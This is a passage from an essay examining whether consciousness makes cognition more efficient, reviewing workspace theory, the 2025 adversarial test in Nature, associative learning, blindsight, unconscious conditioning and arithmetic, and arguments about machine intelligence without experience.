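One way to test whether consciousness helps is to present something to people without their being aware of it and see what they can no longer do with it. If they do worse, consciousness may have been helping, but the same result could occur if consciousness were only a by-product. Stopping a heart ends both the pumping and the thump, although the thump never moved any blood. Similarly, whatever keeps a picture out of awareness may also block an unfelt brain process that does the useful work.

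An experiment that found no loss would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the task doesn't need awareness. Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022) considers the extreme view that conscious perception has no effect on thinking. He finds it hard to reconcile with the fact that people can report what they see only when they see it consciously. A less extreme view is that consciousness enables accurate reporting and nothing else. That would still help groups, which make better decisions when their members can share what they perceive, but it would do little for an animal living alone.

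Another test is to compare species. De Weerd and Dung suggest that if consciousness evolved separately in two lineages and does the same job in both, that is tentative evidence that it always does that job. The efficiency reply depends on the converse, that the job always requires consciousness. To test this, you would look for animals that solved the same problem with as few resources but without experience. You would also have to know which animals have experiences, which is disputed.

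### The global workspace

In global workspace theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, consciousness has a role that sounds like a way to save resources. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as those for recognising faces, understanding words and planning movements. They compete for a shared workspace that holds very little, and the winner's information goes out to all the others. If you smell smoke while reading, for example, the smell may enter the workspace. You can then name it, remember the pan on the stove and get up.

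A central hub might be efficient because it needs fewer connections. If 100 processes each had a direct line to every other, the brain would need 9,900 one-way lines. With a hub it would need only 200, one in and one out for each process. But the hub can handle only a little information at a time.

This explains why a brain might have a workspace, but not why having one should feel like anything. Mikhalevich argues that the theory fits the by-product reading as well as the first one. Broadcasting makes information available for reasoning and action, which philosophers call access consciousness. Whether the information is also felt, and whether the feeling contributes to reasoning or action, are separate questions.

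In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested the brain version of this theory against Tononi's. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions and pass marks in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull.

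Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both in the planned analysis. A looser analysis found one that did, but the activity came earlier than predicted. Signals from the prefrontal electrodes distinguished faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% for electrodes further back. They didn't show which way a face was turned, although the participants could see this.

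Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the synchrony was brief. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction survived intact. Supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

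The *Nature* experiment tested where and when the brain carries conscious information, not what consciousness is for. Participants saw every picture, so there was no unaware condition for comparison. But the missing information about the direction of faces bears on the efficiency reply. If people experience a face's direction and the prefrontal cortex doesn't broadcast it, either the broadcast happens elsewhere or experience doesn't need one. In the second case, the useful job of broadcasting would be separable from the feeling.

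### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with learning instead. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe a kind of learning so open-ended that no animal could form all the possible associations in its lifetime. It has five features:

- **Compound cues.** The animal can learn about a pattern, such as something black and yellow that buzzes and has a particular smell.
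- **New cues.** The pattern can be one that it has never met and has no built-in reaction to.
- **Chains.** Once it has learned that one cue predicts food or danger, it can learn that another cue predicts the first.
- **Time gaps.** It can connect two events even if the first is over before the second begins.
- **Quick revision.** It can rapidly change its mind about whether something is good or bad.

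Ginsburg and Jablonka then list eight hallmarks that they think most researchers would accept as together enough for consciousness in a living thing. These include a basic global workspace, selective attention, a system for evaluating things, and a distinction between self and other. They argue that learning with all five features requires all eight hallmarks, so an animal that can learn this way is conscious. Their review of the evidence suggests that most vertebrates qualify, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. If so, consciousness evolved at least three times. The evidence is incomplete, because researchers have mostly studied the five features separately.

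Learning of this kind saves resources, since an animal can adapt within its lifetime instead of waiting for selection to change its descendants. In *Learning and the Evolution of Conscious Agents*, Jablonka and Ginsburg propose that the evolution of learning drove the evolution of experience. But the 2020 paper claims only that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness. It doesn't claim that consciousness requires them or makes the learning possible, so experience could accompany the learning without contributing to it.

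Birch and colleagues also accept that people might build a machine that learns in this open-ended way with few or none of the hallmarks. They answer that such a machine would owe its existence to conscious designers, so it wouldn't affect their claim about how consciousness first evolved. This protects their evolutionary claim but not the efficiency reply, which depends on the hallmarks being necessary for this kind of learning. If a machine can learn this way without them, they aren't necessary, whoever built the machine.

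### Blindsight

In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their field of view, yet can respond to things there. Nicholas Humphrey spent years working with Helen, a macaque whose visual cortex had been removed. According to Fitch and colleagues, he found that vision could still guide her behaviour at a fairly high level, and other researchers have found sharp vision and attention-guided responses in some human patients.

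In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) treats blindsight as a model of how most animals perceive the world, with plenty of information and no feeling. He thinks that feeling evolved long after the global workspace, and that only birds and mammals have it. He also thinks its function is to make experiences matter to the animal so that it can't easily ignore them. Ginsburg and Jablonka agree with Humphrey that consciousness has a function, but disagree with him about what that function is and whether fruit flies are conscious.

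Helen is weaker evidence than a human patient, because a monkey can't say whether she sees anything. Even in people, blindsight shows only that some visual tasks can be done without reported awareness. Birch and colleagues predict that patients can learn simple associations about things in the blind area but not the more demanding kinds. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* gives some support for the first half of this prediction, reporting that people with blindsight can learn to associate a cue with a shock.

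### Learning across a gap

If a puff of air hits your eye after a tone enough times, you start to blink at the tone. People can learn this without noticing the connection if the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, none of the 11 participants in one group could describe how the tone and the puff were timed, but they still learned to blink at the tone. Even cats without a midbrain or forebrain have slowly learned which of two tones predicts a shock, then learned the reverse when experimenters swapped the tones.

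Awareness seems to matter when the tone stops before the puff. *Fishnition* describes an experiment by Clark and Squire in which only the people who reported the connection between the two learned to blink. This suggests that awareness helps the brain remember the first event until the second one happens.

Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, tested a harder version with 81 people. Participants heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing, felt a vibration on one hand, and then, 0.8 seconds after the vibration ended, heard either a neutral sound or a loud, unpleasant noise. For some participants, animal words with a left-hand vibration and clothing words with a right-hand vibration were followed by the neutral sound, and the opposite pairings were followed by the noise. In the main part of the experiment, each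 kind of word and each hand came before the noise exactly half the time, so participants could predict the noise only by combining the two.

Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had worked out the rule and 31 hadn't. Only those who had worked it out showed signs of learning in their brain activity, such as a larger slow wave before the loud noise. But the experimenters hadn't assigned people to be aware or unaware, and even before the loud noises began, those who later worked out the rule showed stronger signs of attention to the vibrations. Attention may therefore have produced both the awareness and the learning.

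Pavlov and colleagues also cite an analysis of thirty earlier studies that found no compelling evidence of fear learning without awareness. But *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people's skin and pupils reacted more strongly to a hidden cue associated with something unpleasant. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites reports of learning across a gap during sleep and under anaesthesia. *Fishnition* cites such learning in patients in a vegetative state, although some unresponsive patients turn out to be aware.

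If even some of these reports are right, awareness isn't necessary for learning across a gap, though it may make such learning easier. *Animal sentience* adds that this ability is weak evidence of consciousness in other species, because a honeybee may connect events in time by an unconscious method that people don't use. It would be stronger evidence if the species also had other abilities that awareness seems to help in people, such as quickly reversing what they have learned.

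### Sums that nobody saw

In 2012 Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do arithmetic without awareness. They showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye, which can keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for some time. The hidden picture was a calculation, such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". People then responded faster to a visible number if it was the right answer, 2, than if it was 3 or 5. The effect appeared for subtraction but, oddly, not for addition. Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the results didn't fully support the claim.

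It is hard to be sure that nobody saw the sum. *Regressive research* notes that only three of Sklar's nine experiments on arithmetic and reading included an objective test of awareness. Such tests can mislead if researchers use them to decide afterwards whose results to keep. Suppose everyone sees enough of the hidden picture to answer 60% of questions about it correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On a short test, some people will score 50% or less through bad luck. If researchers keep only those people, the group will look unaware, but it would average 60% on a second test. The "unconscious" effect could therefore come from what they saw.

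Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Snopes (2017), the fact-checking site, describes a replication that reported unconscious addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the original result. Moors and Hesselmann found a coding error in the replication. The effect disappeared when they corrected the error, and the paper was retracted by its authors. Moors told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that there was no strong evidence for the effect. A later paper in the same journal, *A direct replication*, used 94 participants. The entry for it in FORRT's database of replications, *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, records a success for subtraction, with a weak effect.

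Amir Tal and Liad Mudrik tested another finding from 2012, that people could do sums by following instructions they couldn't see. Their two large experiments, reported in *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules* (2024), failed to find the effect. They also list other failed replications, including one of Mudrik's own. She had reported in 2011 that people unconsciously combine an object with the scene around it, but she and a colleague couldn't repeat the result in a larger study.

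The brain can apparently get some meaning from a number without awareness, even if it can't do a whole sum. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes experiments in which people judged whether a visible number was above or below 5. They answered faster if the visible number followed a hidden one on the same side of 5.

The replications may have failed because multi-step calculation needs consciousness, or because hiding a sum makes it too faint to use. Tal and Mudrik caution that failing to find an unconscious ability doesn't prove there isn't one.

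### Teeth, gizzards and blood

Mammals grind their food with teeth, while many birds grind it in a gizzard with stones they have swallowed. Biologists call such pairs analogous structures. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use these structures, and the example of a robot arm that works without blood, to support the view that consciousness is one of several ways to do a job.

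We can tell that a gizzard does the job of teeth because we know what teeth do. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody understands precisely why experience evolved in humans, so it is unclear how they can know that something else could do its job.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who didn't know what blood does could still watch a robot arm lift a box and conclude that lifting boxes doesn't require blood. They only need to know what the whole arm does. Similarly, if a machine without experiences could learn, plan and handle unfamiliar problems using no more resources than a person, none of those things would require consciousness, whatever consciousness does in people.

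The main difficulty is telling whether a machine has experiences. You can open a robot arm and see that it contains no blood, but there is no such check for feelings. Most people are confident that Deep Blue had none, but it only played chess. A machine that could do nearly everything a person does would be a much better test of what consciousness adds, but people would disagree much more about whether it felt anything.

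Yudkowsky and Soares also draw their comparisons from problems already known to have several solutions. Even these problems can have a requirement that every solution shares. Birds need feathers to fly, and bats and helicopters don't, but all three need lift. Consciousness could be one option among many, like feathers, or something every efficient planner will have, like lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares think consciousness is like feathers, which birds use to fly but aircraft do not need. Evolution rarely finds the best solution, and they expect that an AI which began with some of the machinery of consciousness would find "twenty other ways to do the work more efficiently" and discard it. They suspect that human consciousness is full of complicated detail, but Mikhalevich finds no independent evidence for this kind of assumption. Some features of conscious thinking look more like lift, which birds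 and aircraft both need. Any system made of many specialised parts needs some way to share information between them, though it might be able to do this without feeling anything.

They also concede that a brain which worked without feeling "might need extra parts" to do what feeling does in us, but they don't estimate how many. A few would make no practical difference. The efficiency reply would be much stronger if the number grew quickly with the difficulty of the task, as it does for some of the systems without feedback that are unconscious under Tononi's theory.

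### Intelligence without experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also separates intelligence from consciousness, but on biological grounds. He treats intelligence as what a system can do, and thinks experience probably depends on features of living bodies that computers don't have. A computer could therefore become very capable without feeling anything.

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, cites Seth and Koch in support of treating intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions. He suggests that people expect them to rise together because they may do so in animals. Unlike Seth, who doubts it, he assumes that the right computation could produce consciousness. He argues that current AI systems lack it because nothing ties their words to perception and action in the way that experience requires. He acknowledges that these assumptions are unproven. Yudkowsky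 and Soares also think that silicon could in principle support experience.

All of them conclude that a system could be intelligent without being conscious, but we can infer little from this about how efficient it would be. If Seth is right, a clever computer needn't feel anything, because it isn't alive. It could still use far more energy or data than a living brain doing the same task, and the brain's ability to feel might be part of the reason.

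To argue that consciousness alone wouldn't make AI a threat to humanity's survival, VanRullen imagines making an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence, so that it is no more capable than before. This assumes that consciousness can be added without affecting intelligence, which anyone who accepts the efficiency reply would dispute.

VanRullen allows for an exception, which he calls "conscious supremacy". If abilities such as deliberate reasoning or monitoring one's own thoughts depend on consciousness, AI systems without it will eventually stop improving. Companies that wanted to go further would have to build conscious machines, intentionally or not. He considers this possible but doesn't make it his main scenario.

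He takes the term from Ken Mogi, who suggested that some tasks might be radically easier for conscious minds, which he compared to quantum computers. Mogi's version is closer to the efficiency reply, because it concerns how hard a task is rather than whether an unconscious system could do it. Arithmetic is a poor candidate for such a task, because a pocket calculator does it with far less energy than a brain, even though people struggle to do it without awareness.
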